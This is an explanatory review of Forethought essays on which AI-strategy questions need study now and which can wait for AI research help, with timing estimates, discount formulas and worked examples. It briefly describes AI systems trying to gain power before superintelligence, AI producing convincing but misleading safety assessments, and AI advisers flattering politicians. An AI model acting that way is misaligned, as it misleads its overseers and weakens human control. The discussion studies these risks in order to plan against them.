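Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted *Which questions can't we punt?* on 23 February 2026. The post uses "we", and the co-author is probably Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research consultant with a doctorate in mathematics. Forethought's page on him lists three other 2026 pieces that the two wrote with colleagues.

Strategy researchers are scarce now, and AI may soon make their work much easier. A paper written today therefore achieves little unless someone uses it before then, or it brings AI's help sooner or improves it. Vaintrob concludes that researchers should start with the decisions people will face before the help arrives, and ask what those people would need to know to decide well.

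The cut-off comes a month or two after capacity has grown a hundredfold, when the new researchers have had time to produce results. Counting from February 2026, the essay's guess of five years puts the hundredfold increase in early 2031, and its full range runs from August 2027 to early 2041. Capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to reach that level in five years, but only 36% a year to reach it in 15.

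If capacity grew at a constant rate over the five years, about 60% of the period's strategy research would take place in the final year. So even within the early period, researchers in 2027 should usually defer a question that nobody needs answered until 2031. Vaintrob argues that the same is true deep into an intelligence explosion, when waiting will still bring more and better labour, so people should keep deferring whatever can wait.

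The cut-off depends on AI's ability to do strategy research, not its general abilities. If AI gets good at strategy late, as in Cotra's unlucky ordering, a lot could happen before then, possibly including attempts to seize power with AI's help, and people would have to deal with it largely on their own. Someone who doubts that AI will be good at strategy should therefore defer fewer questions.

Vaintrob also assumes that AI progress will be fairly continuous, so that small transformations come before large ones. If progress jumped suddenly, the extra capacity could arrive too late to help. Vaintrob recommends a low-effort first attempt at an answer even where waiting looks right, in case the judgement about timing is wrong.

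### What to study before the help arrives

*Which questions can't we punt?* sorts the questions worth studying now into five clusters. One is about the early period: which capabilities will come first, whether the industry will shrink to a few companies, and which institutions will fall behind. Forecasters can already predict single quantities reasonably well, but Vaintrob thinks this isn't enough to show where to intervene.

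Another group of questions concerns challenges that may arrive early. Researchers need to know whether AI systems could try to gain power before they become superintelligent, whether AI makes coups or biological attacks more likely in the next few years, and which of society's checks and balances need repair. A less dramatic danger is that AI systems slow strategy researchers down by flooding the field with convincing rubbish.

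A third cluster concerns what state the world should be in when the early period ends. For instance, it might matter a lot how widely power is spread or which decisions people can still reverse. Vaintrob would look ahead only to about the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold. She doubts that reasoning backwards from the distant future to the present would give trustworthy results, because it requires guessing correctly about several eras in a row, each with options that nobody has thought of yet.

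Researchers can also start from what people can change now, which is the fourth cluster. One of the largest opportunities is to influence the order in which uses of AI arrive. For example, a government could fund better forecasting tools this year so that they are in use before AI-run companies become common. Some of these choices have risks as well as benefits, since a tool that helps countries agree on a treaty could also help conspirators agree on a plot.

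The fifth cluster consists of foundational questions, such as what kind of thing an AI system is and whether a group of people and AI systems working together counts as one agent or many. One reader of the essay doubted these were worth the time because progress is slow and good work is hard to recognise. Vaintrob's best reply is that AI may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, a good concept developed in 2027 could improve the work of thousands of AI systems doing strategy research in 2031, when an ordinary policy paper of the same age would be obsolete.

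Work on technical safety offers some support for that order of events. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and hopes this work can later help automate conceptual work safely. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that AI could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even without attempting sabotage, because so much of the research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise.

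But if people can't judge an AI system's new concept, they will have similar trouble judging a human's. The reader's doubt is a reason to be selective about which concepts to work on now. A study of what it means for an AI agent to "act for" a government department could help a court decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, and lawyers could test it on real cases. A general theory of agency couldn't be tested this way and should usually wait.

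### Areas where waiting is the default

For subjects that mostly concern the later stages of AI development, Vaintrob reverses the burden of proof. A question in one of these areas should wait unless there is a specific reason to study it now, and the importance or neglect of the area as a whole isn't enough. The table gives the essay's main examples. (Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other's reasoning.)

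| Area | Can wait | Worth some work now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living with superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI, and what courts do that someone must keep doing |
| AI safety | Plans for a superintelligence that appears in an otherwise unchanged world | Risks from early systems, and the pressures that shape which systems get built |
| Coups that require very strong AI | Direct defences | Nearer-term coups, alliances against later ones, and the effect of precedents |
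| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | Rough study of what might happen in the medium term |
| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |
| AI welfare | Which software set-ups are better for an AI's welfare | Temporary precautions, and early decisions that would be hard to reverse |
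| Acausal trade | Detailed arguments | Basic concepts, and any cases that matter early |

AI welfare is the most contested of these. One reader agreed that the detailed questions could wait but thought other welfare research was much more urgent, mainly because it could stop bad norms from becoming fixed. For example, a company might train its models to deny having feelings because that avoids awkward questions. If every other company copied it, people in 2031 might treat the denials as evidence that AI systems have no feelings, and systems trained this way would be poor advisers on the question.

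The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Vaintrob also wants research on which early decisions are likely to last. Both sides support studying precautions that take little effort and leaving the details of a good digital life until later. They disagree about how much of the field's time this research deserves, which depends on how quickly norms are becoming fixed.

### Problems that later AI can't take over

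*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (Forethought, March 2025), makes a more general case against relying on later AI. It first describes a tempting argument for working only on alignment. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can solve the other problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for AI help. Searching for new drugs by hand today will make little difference once AI can search far faster, and technology for reshaping people's preferences will probably arrive late enough that most preparation for it can wait. They disagree with waiting when problems will arrive before AI can help, when opportunities will close early, and when the decisions are about the AI help itself.

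The clearest example of a problem that could arrive early is people seizing power with AI's help. AI that helps a president or chief executive take control doesn't need to be as capable as AI that takes control alone, because these leaders already have money, staff and authority. If they succeeded, a later superintelligence couldn't easily restore the balance of power, because they would control it.

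Some opportunities close because early rules become precedents. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build during an intelligence explosion. Others close because people act slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, and an official who first hears of an intelligence explosion when it starts will be deciding what to do while still learning the basics. Politicians and company heads also tend to keep their posts for years, so voters and boards may already have chosen the people who will be in charge.

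A reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* raised a related objection about physical preparations. Strategy research is almost pure thinking, so AI may speed it up enormously, but a system for detecting new diseases, for example, also needs laboratories, equipment and trained staff. Suppose a country needs such a system by 2031 and building it takes four years. The country has to choose a design in 2027, even if AI could produce a better one in an afternoon by 2030. The case for waiting can still hold, but researchers have to set their deadlines by the date when construction must begin.

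Researchers also need time to prepare for public debates. Another reader argued for studying some subjects early, in case a misleading event brings them to public attention. If millions of people become convinced that a popular chatbot is suffering, politicians will choose from whatever proposals exist at the time. Vaintrob partly agrees, predicting that ideas and alliances from the early period may last and warning against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI's advice on strategy. So when the public is about to discover a subject, researchers need at least a short, sound answer by the time the debate starts, which could be years before any law passes.

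MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign. The United States and China could both promise now that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all. For example, if a country values resources in proportion to their square root, the guarantee is worth 45% as much as having everything, and the gamble is worth 20%.

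Early work can also affect when AI's help arrives, who gets it and what the advice is like. An AI adviser could flatter a politician or challenge the politician's assumptions, and developers are already making choices that influence which it does. People can sometimes delay the problem instead. For example, an agreement not to launch settlement missions beyond the Solar System would leave more time for AI to help decide the rules for settlement.

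MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the date of each problem with the arrival of superintelligence, while Vaintrob uses the hundredfold increase in strategy research, which would usually come earlier. More problems arrive after this earlier cut-off, so more of them can wait. Vaintrob's cut-off is better for research, because an AI system doesn't have to be superintelligent to write a useful report on treaty design. The date of superintelligence matters more for problems where people need AI to carry out the solution as well as find it.

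### A list of tests

These arguments can be turned into a procedure. The order of its steps matters because the early ones can rule out a question before anyone spends much time on it.

1. Split the question into parts, and name the decision that each part would inform. If nobody can name one, that part can wait. This applies to foundational questions too.
2. Find the last useful date for an answer. Start from the date of the decision and subtract the time needed to negotiate, pass laws, build things and persuade people. If a norm is about to set or a chance for a deal is about to close, use that date instead.
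3. Estimate when AI that can answer the question will be available to someone who would use it for that purpose. If this is later than the last useful date, people may have to study that part now.
4. Check whether people can see far enough ahead to answer it. If they can't, they should study a broader version or look for a way to delay the decision.
5. If AI's help should come in time, look for slow steps that extra labour can't shorten, and for small pieces of work that would make the help better or bring it sooner. Start only those now.
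6. Write a short first answer to whatever remains, and leave it.

Importance isn't on the list because it doesn't determine whether a question is urgent. A question about the whole future of humanity can wait if good help will come in time, while a fairly small question about reporting rules may need an answer sooner. Importance should affect how much effort a question gets. So should the chance that the help never comes, which makes it less attractive to defer any question.

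Step 3 is the hardest because the range for the hundredfold increase covers more than 13 years. The tests help most when the last useful date falls near one end of that range or outside it.

### What developers should report about automated research

The decision here is what laws and voluntary agreements should require companies to disclose about AI doing their research. Christiano expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two of November 2026, and wants work on transparency to begin immediately. Suppose the gains come at the end of that period, in November 2028, and governments want good data by then. If passing a law takes a year and companies need six months to start collecting the figures, the decision has to be made by May 2027. That is three months before the earliest date in Vaintrob's range.

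Even if Christiano is wrong about the timing, starting late also means losing data. A company that starts measuring in 2029 can't go back and ask its staff how much AI helped them in a typical week of 2027. Collecting several years of data takes several years, and AI can't speed that up.

This problem is also clear enough to work on, because it concerns things companies are doing now. One task is to define a trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people agree in advance on what will count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development but did none of it end to end, so Anthropic was either about halfway to that trigger or hadn't started, depending on whether "automated" means leading the work or doing it end to end.

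Reporting also helps with course setting in Ord's sense, since it could show everyone outside the companies that crunch time has begun. People should study reporting now, but they can wait to work out what companies should report once AI does nearly all the research and no person can follow it in detail. A law could allow for this by letting a regulator change the list of measures later.

### How to keep checks on power working

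When AI systems do much of a government's work, some limits on its leaders may disappear. A president who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. A leader with obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Several parts of this question need answers early. Before an agency replaces staff with AI, someone should work out which of their jobs included an unofficial power to say no. Developers and governments also have to decide what an AI system should do when given an order that may be illegal. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. It would need a rule for how sure it must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before refusing it. Such rules could set precedents, because later, more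 capable systems may inherit them.

Governments may adopt AI slowly, which would leave more time, but military and intelligence agencies could adopt it sooner. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials limiting access to the best models and moving control of AI policy towards intelligence agencies. Officials often partly reverse these steps, but Leicht observes that part of each change usually remains. Leicht thinks more government control is inevitable, and wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

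Future AI help is also a weaker reason to wait on this question than on most, because the people who would lose from stronger checks may control the best models or decide who else can use them. Agreement is easier to reach now, while almost every politician can imagine the other party in charge of an AI-run government. A party that expected to hold power when those systems arrived would have less reason to accept limits on that power.

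Most of this question should therefore be studied now. Forethought has started this work with Stefan Torges's *Single points of failure in military AI command* in October 2026 and *Paths to extreme power concentration* in November. A complete constitution for a society run alongside superintelligent agents can wait, because nobody yet knows what those agents will be like or whether today's legal institutions will still exist.

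### How to divide resources in space

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and think the first settlers might be able to defend each star system indefinitely. On importance alone, settling space would rank well above reporting rules. But the decision about who gets which galaxy can wait, as Vaintrob recommends, because AI should be able to help by the time it is made, and today's researchers know very little about who will make it or what they will want.

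Rules for the Solar System may need attention sooner. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years with little change. If they are right about the timing, negotiators could soon set a precedent on asteroid mining that affects much larger claims later. Most of the urgency disappears if the talks slip into the 2030s, so researchers should check the timetable first.

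Reaching a deal before anyone knows who will win is also harder for space than for most areas. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a Forethought podcast from November 2026, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A country that expects to be that far ahead has less reason to promise equal shares. Other countries have a strong interest in reaching an agreement before Starship is in regular service.

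The most useful early work may be on delay. A temporary ban on missions beyond the Solar System without broad international approval would sacrifice almost nothing today, because nobody is ready to send one. It would also reduce the incentive to race. Another Forethought article describes how a free-for-all could lead people to use up vast resources to get their probes to distant stars slightly sooner, though it is unclear how much they would waste. Someone has to work out how to word such a ban, how to detect violations and when the ban should end. A handful of specialists could do that and follow the mining talks without taking many people away from the other two questions.

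## Calculating the value of working on a question now

Sorting questions by date shows which ones should probably wait, but not how much a researcher loses by studying one of them anyway. Ord proposed a way to calculate this in the first comment beneath *Which questions can't we punt?*. (He was the reader who doubted that anyone could be 90% sure of AI's help.)

The calculation needs one probability, p. This is the chance that AI will do about 100 times as much work on a question as people can do beforehand, and do it before anyone needs the answer. If that happens, an hour of research today is worth about a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been worth. If it doesn't, the hour keeps its full value. On average, the hour keeps this fraction of its value:

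(1 − p) + p/100

The table shows the result for a few illustrative values of p. The research teams and probabilities in the other worked examples below are also illustrative.

| p | Value that present work keeps | How much better the work must be to make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no better |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.109 | 9 times |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 50 times |

Ord disagrees with Vaintrob's default of waiting and concludes that timing should count for a lot but shouldn't rule out a question by itself, because one person's options often differ in value by more than a factor of two. Suppose a space lawyer could do work worth 3 units on space treaties, before any discount, or 1 unit on reporting rules that nobody else will study in time. At p = 0.5, the treaty work is still worth 1.5 units, so the lawyer should choose it. At p = 0.9, it is worth only 0.33 units, so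 the lawyer should work on the reporting rules instead.

Setting p at 45%, the estimate for public-interest strategy as a whole, would leave present work with about 0.55 of its value. But each question needs its own estimate of p. It is close to 0 for designing a reporting law that must be ready by May 2027, and much higher for deciding how to divide up galaxies.

### Why a hundred times the work means a hundredth of the value

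Ord's calculation assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the total work on a question brings the same benefit. If the benefit is the logarithm of the total work R, one more hour adds 1/R, so an hour is worth a hundredth as much once the total is 100 times as large.

Cotton-Barratt defended this assumption on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, years before the exchange with Ord. Suppose a field has roughly equal numbers of problems that take a month, a year and a decade, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, each doubling of their total effort solves about as many problems as the last doubling. As evidence, he cites American approvals of new drugs, which have risen roughly linearly while the resources going into drug research have grown exponentially.

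The pattern does not hold at the very beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Strategy research on an intelligence explosion is a new field, so the square root may fit it better.

The argument also works only if no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. That may be false for strategy, where one good idea for verifying a treaty could matter more than a hundred competent reports.

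### Dividing ten researchers among three questions

The same assumption gives a rule for dividing a team. Let x be the total human work on a question, Y the AI work that may come later, and w the question's importance. The expected benefit is

w × [(1 − p) ln x + p ln(x + Y)]

and one more unit of human work adds

w × [(1 − p)/x + p/(x + Y)].

If Y is very large, the second term is close to zero. In the best division of effort, an extra hour adds the same value on every question, since otherwise the team could gain by moving an hour from one question to another. So w(1 − p)/x must be the same for every question, which makes x proportional to w(1 − p). For equally important questions, effort should be proportional to 1 − p.

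A hypothetical case has ten researchers and three questions, which could be what developers should report (p = 0), how to keep checks on power working (p = 0.5), and how to divide resources in space (p = 0.9).

| p | Researchers, if all three matter equally | If the third matters five times as much | If all matter equally and returns follow a square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
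| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In the first version, one person spends about three days a week on space. The middle question gets half as much work as the most urgent one. That half is still far more than the quick first answer Vaintrob recommends for questions that can wait.

The rule applies to the total work on each question, including work already done. If the reporting question had already received four researcher-years of useful work, the best split of the team's next year would be about 4.8, 4.4 and 0.9.

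With square-root returns, effort should be proportional to (1 − p)², and the space question gets almost nobody. The first few hours on a neglected question are less valuable relative to later ones on this curve, so the team loses less by ignoring it. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a family of such curves, in which the value of an extra hour is proportional to R^(−η). Logarithmic returns have η = 1 and square-root returns have η = 0.5. Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 to model returns on donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends. That value would put the split at 8.6, 1.4 and 0.02.

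In a comment on that post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards his original assumptions for estimating how hard it is to find important breakthroughs. He thought the alternative might be better for funders, who can always find more mediocre research to pay for. The choice of curve hardly affects the ranking, but it determines whether a question at p = 0.9 deserves a part-time researcher or only an occasional afternoon of work.

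### Allowing for different amounts of help

Ord assumed that AI will do either nothing or exactly 100 times as much work as people, which is unlikely. He wasn't sure of the best way to relax this assumption, but there is a simple way under logarithmic returns. If later work is L times present work, an hour of work today keeps 1/(1 + L) of its value, and the discount is the average of that fraction over the possible values of L, weighted by their probability.

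Suppose there is a 30% chance of no later work, a 30% chance of 9 times as much, and a 40% chance of 99 times as much. Present work then keeps

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/10 + 0.4 × 1/100 = 0.334

of its value. Nine-tenths of this comes from the 30% chance of no help at all. Someone who used the average amount of help, about 42 times present work, would get 0.023 and give up on the question far too soon.

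The total also depends on what "no help" means. If human researchers would later do as much work again without AI, an hour today would be worth half as much in that case, and the total would fall from 0.334 to 0.184. A forecaster's time is therefore better spent on estimating how much research would get done without AI's help than on whether AI will multiply strategy research by 100 or by 1,000.

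L should include only work that people can use. If AI did 99 times as much work but experts could check only a tenth of it, L would be about 10. At p = 0.9, present work would then keep 0.18 of its value rather than 0.109.

### How sure anyone can be of AI's help

One of the essay's authors replied to the comment, presumably Cotton-Barratt, since Ord's answer begins "Thanks Owen". Ord and Cotton-Barratt agreed on the mathematics but not on how high p can go. Cotton-Barratt argued that p could exceed 90% because a technological singularity would bring so much progress.

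Ord accepts such high confidence for a few questions. He added to his list of obstacles that researchers outside the companies might lack access to the tools. Even unlikely obstacles would lower p. With three independent obstacles that each have a 4% chance, p could be at most 88%.

The disagreement matters because small changes in p have large effects when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the value of present work by more than four-fifths, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.59 cuts it by less than a fifth. Two people who agree that AI will almost certainly help could therefore differ fivefold in how much they value a late-stage project.

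By the end of the exchange, both attributed their disagreement to starting from different defaults. Cotton-Barratt starts from a world where strategy research gets its upgrade in time and then considers departures from it, while Ord gives that world no special status. Cotton-Barratt would base part of the field's effort on his starting point, but not all of it.

Later events support Ord on this point. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came within four months of the essay's publication, and loss of access was one of the obstacles he described. A short interruption is weak evidence about a whole intelligence explosion, but it suggests keeping p below 90% for any question that outsiders would have to answer at a particular time.

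### Planning for the worlds without help

Cotton-Barratt also objected to treating p as a discount at all. He argued that if present work is valuable mainly when AI's help doesn't come, researchers should ask what would be useful in those worlds specifically. The discount assumes that an hour of work achieves as much in those worlds as it would have if nobody had expected AI's help, but it may achieve more or less.

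If AI's help fails to arrive because the intelligence explosion happens inside one secretive company, its leaders might never read an outsider's paper on checks and balances, however good it is. If help fails to arrive because AI stays bad at strategy for years, officials would still depend on human advice and might read the same paper closely.

If work is m times as effective in the worlds without help, it keeps m(1 − p) + p/100 of its value. At p = 0.9, this is 0.309 if m = 3 and 0.042 if m = 1/3. Cotton-Barratt thinks worlds without timely help look significantly worse, but he doesn't know whether people have more or less influence over them.

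Ord agreed that conditioning on these worlds is technically correct. He finds it easy enough within a project, where a researcher can imagine that no AI advice will arrive, but harder when choosing between projects. One compromise is to choose the question using the simple discount, then write as if no AI advice will arrive. For a study of space treaties, this would mean drafting clauses that a diplomat could use unaided, rather than listing topics for future AI researchers.

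Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly separates how likely a scenario is from how much good people can do in it. It estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future is worth 30–50% more when full automation of AI research comes by 2035 than by 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the later scenario would then do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one.

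Forethought still thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the early scenario, because they can reduce the risk more there. Work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, which includes much of strategy research, probably has the most leverage when automation is more than ten years away. These estimates are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that a strategy researcher can always do the most in the most urgent scenario.

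### Uncertain dates

Because the date of the hundredfold increase in strategy research is uncertain, p should change gradually with a decision's due date. Vaintrob's central guess is early 2031, but the full range runs from 2027 to 2041, so p should be nearly the same for a decision due in December 2030 as for one due in June 2031. Treating the central guess as certain would set p at 0 for the first decision and 1 for the second, which would rule questions in or out instead of discounting them gradually.

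Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that people should plan with a wide range of dates, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them give wide ranges themselves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to first match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord reads this forecast as a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later.

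Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date they like best. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor shouldn't ignore it just because experts also find "no eruption" credible. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because the uncertainty will probably last until events are under way, when only blunt responses are possible.

For some questions, the deadline moves with AI progress. If AI arrives late, probes capable of settling other star systems will probably arrive late too, so the value of studying space depends more on the order of events than on the year. Deadlines set by the calendar, such as an election or the expiry of a treaty, don't move with AI progress.

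The research can also come too late. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He puts the chance that AI powerful enough to take over the world will arrive within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. If someone's best option before considering AI would take five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

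That 80% covers only the risk that the book arrives too late. If the book addresses a question with p = 0.5, and the two risks are independent, it keeps 0.8 × 0.505, or about 0.40, of its value. In practice the risks are linked. Fast AI progress could make the book late and also bring AI's help early, in which case the loss from lateness would matter less.

One reader of *Broad Timelines* thinks that most people should focus on early dates anyway. This reader puts the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at 50%, expects people to have more influence if it comes soon, and thinks work aimed at early dates usually remains useful later. On that estimate, a book that takes five years to write loses half its expected value if it has to be finished before full automation. Another reader had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon.

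A strategy researcher can partly answer this objection by publishing in stages. Someone writing a book on courts and AI could release a short guide for judges in the first year, which would still be useful if the book came out too late.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a related reason to prefer early problems. If the number of researchers keeps growing, a risk that arrives soon will have received less work by the time people face it than a later risk, so an extra hour on it is worth more. This supports Vaintrob's priority on the early period, even if AI never becomes good at strategy.

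### Where the formula fails

These calculations assume that an hour of work now is interchangeable with an hour of work later, so that only the total matters. This assumption fails when the work has to be done in sequence. Suppose a method of inspecting data centres needs four field trials, each lasting six months and depending on the results of the one before. Governments need the method in 30 months, and AI will be able to help in 18. If nobody starts until AI can help, there will be time for at most two trials, however many AI researchers are available.

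The value of p is 0 for the trials, because AI can't do them in time, but it may still be high for analysing the results. So a researcher should apply the formula to each part of a project separately, then check whether the parts other than the serial one are useful without it.

The formula also undervalues work that improves AI's later research. Suppose a clearer concept of what it means to act for a government makes AI strategy researchers 1% more productive. With logarithmic returns, the gain when AI's help arrives is ln 1.01, or about 0.01, however many AI researchers there are. At p = 0.9, the average gain is 0.009. Doing 10% more ordinary work on the question now would produce about the same gain (0.1 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.010).

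In other cases the formula overstates the value of present work. A half-finished study might be useless unless AI helps complete it, yet most of its calculated value comes from scenarios where that help isn't available. A researcher who can't finish a useful piece before the deadline shouldn't count the 1 − p.

### Raising the chance of AI's help

Instead of studying a question now, people can try to make it more likely that AI will help with it later. Ord and Cotton-Barratt both think this could be important, and the same mathematics can be used to compare the two options.

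Suppose that p is 0.5 and that AI, if it helps, does 99 times as much work as people have done, making the total 100 times as large. Its help then adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the benefit. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.046 to the expected benefit. Doing 10% more work now adds almost the same amount, 0.5 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.048.

For a question at p = 0.9, doing 10% more work now is worth only about as much as raising p by a fifth of a percentage point. If AI later does 9 times as much work as is done now, rather than 99 times, each percentage point added to p is worth half as much.

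A single change, such as a developer reserving AI labour for public-interest research, could raise p for many questions at once. If a tenth of a field's researchers moved to securing such a change, each question at p = 0.5 would lose about 0.053 in value from present work, and they would have to raise p by about 1.1 percentage points to offset the loss. Suppose ten people in a field of 100 together had a 1 in 10 chance of persuading a developer to make a commitment that raised p by 15 points. The expected gain would be 1.5 points, enough to justify moving them.

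## Preparing to use AI for strategy research

Outsiders can also make AI more likely to help with strategy research without persuading a developer. A research group can find out which of its tasks AI does well, and a ministry can change the rules that keep its staff from using the best models.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for starting early. They expect companies to build most of the valuable uses of AI soon after they become possible, so nobody could bring an important one forward by decades. But outsiders might bring a use forward by months or even years if it offers little profit or few people have thought of it. That could change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI will be able to design a dangerous virus in June 2030 and to plan a good defence in September. Bringing the defence forward by four months would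 put it first. One group can often speed up a defence alone, whereas delaying the dangerous capability might require many companies to agree.

In 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up helpful uses of AI. They expected more than half might reasonably do so later.

### Finding out what AI can do

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy should keep testing how well AI can do its grantees' work, including Forethought's. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within AI's abilities. Comparing 40 countries' rules on reporting AI incidents would qualify. When a task doesn't qualify, such as deciding whether a government should sign a treaty, a group could separate out one part of it, like listing the objections each signatory might raise.

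Groups should time tasks with and without AI instead of relying on impressions. In a randomised trial that Cotra describes, METR found that AI slowed software developers down, though she didn't expect this to last. A strategy group could run a smaller trial every three months on 20 tasks, including some new ones in case the old ones have entered a model's training data. If a researcher needs six hours to summarise a law and four to check and correct an AI summary, using AI saves two hours. If checking and correcting takes seven hours, the researcher should keep doing the task and the group should test again next quarter.

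Groups also need to write down what good work looks like. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest saving working notes and conversations as well as finished reports, and collecting examples of mistakes. For instance, an expert might mark every place where a draft treats a minister's promise as settled law. With 200 such errors on file, the group could test how many a new model finds and how often it flags correct passages.

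Publishing these examples could help developers train better models, but it would spoil them as a test. A sensible compromise is to publish half and keep the rest private.

### Tools for forecasting, checking arguments and negotiating

Forecasting tools are the most advanced of the three. Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that they are usually ordinary leading models with software added to guide them through a long research process. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes how such a tool might handle a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn it into several precise questions, look up comparable past cases, estimate the probabilities, and explain how the precise questions differ from what the user meant.

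Organisations already pay for such tools. The start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. On ordinary questions, the tools forecast about as well as the best people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a July 2026 comparison used human scores from 2024. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI also won a tournament against current human forecasters in September.

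Strategy researchers often need to know what effect a policy would have, such as whether licensing automated AI research in the United States would lead China to do the same. Even a correct estimate of how likely China is to license it if the United States does wouldn't show this, because one accident could push both countries to act. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on such causal questions with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and see how the results differ, which nobody can do with real countries.

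AI progress is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it soon did. A strategy group should therefore trust these tools more on whether a parliament will pass a bill than on when crunch time will start.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, as well as its probability. Forethought proposes a scenario tool for this, in which AI systems play the companies and governments while another acts as referee. The tool would run a scenario hundreds of times and report the main turning points. But if the referee wrongly assumed that governments act quickly, every run would contain the same mistake.

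Besides looking up facts, a tool for checking arguments could trace the effects of each new piece of information through a database of what a group believes, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe. If a group had written 30 papers assuming that open-weight models lag four months behind the leading models, and a new measurement put the gap at two months, the tool would list the conclusions that need another look.

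In negotiations, AI could search through thousands of possible agreements and estimate what each party would think of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest using AI delegates that exchange secret information, agree on terms, and then forget everything except the deal. This could help two countries that would both accept inspections but don't want to reveal what they are hiding.

The uses so far are simpler. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) mentions a course for conflict mediators. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy, said AI helps negotiators draft agreements and can then revise them to reflect Russia's position better, according to Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*. He didn't say whether he had used it in the talks on Ukraine. One side can already get this kind of help from a chatbot. A tool that both sides trust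 is harder to build, so it's a better use of a research group's time. Builders should also guard against misuse by plotters and, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn, by anyone who wants to make credible threats.

### Doing strategy or learning to automate it

One reader of Vaintrob's essay on which questions can wait wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, or whether its staff should instead spend all their time making sure that the handover to AI goes well.

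If two researchers spent a year on preparation and 1,000 automated researchers started useful work a week earlier as a result, that week would add about 19 years of research, almost ten times what the two would have done themselves. Even with a one in five chance of success, the expected gain is nearly twice the research the two gave up. This comparison overstates the value of the automated research, though, because an hour of research is worth less when there is so much of it. The extra week would matter most if a major decision were due right after it.

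People who do strategy research now can inform decisions made before AI can help, and their work will still be useful if AI never does. They also learn what to ask AI for. The same reader noted that it is easier to hire someone for a job you already know how to do well, and suggested that doing a lot of strategy might even be the best way to produce training data. Starting now also gives people more time for serial problems that extra AI labour can't speed up.

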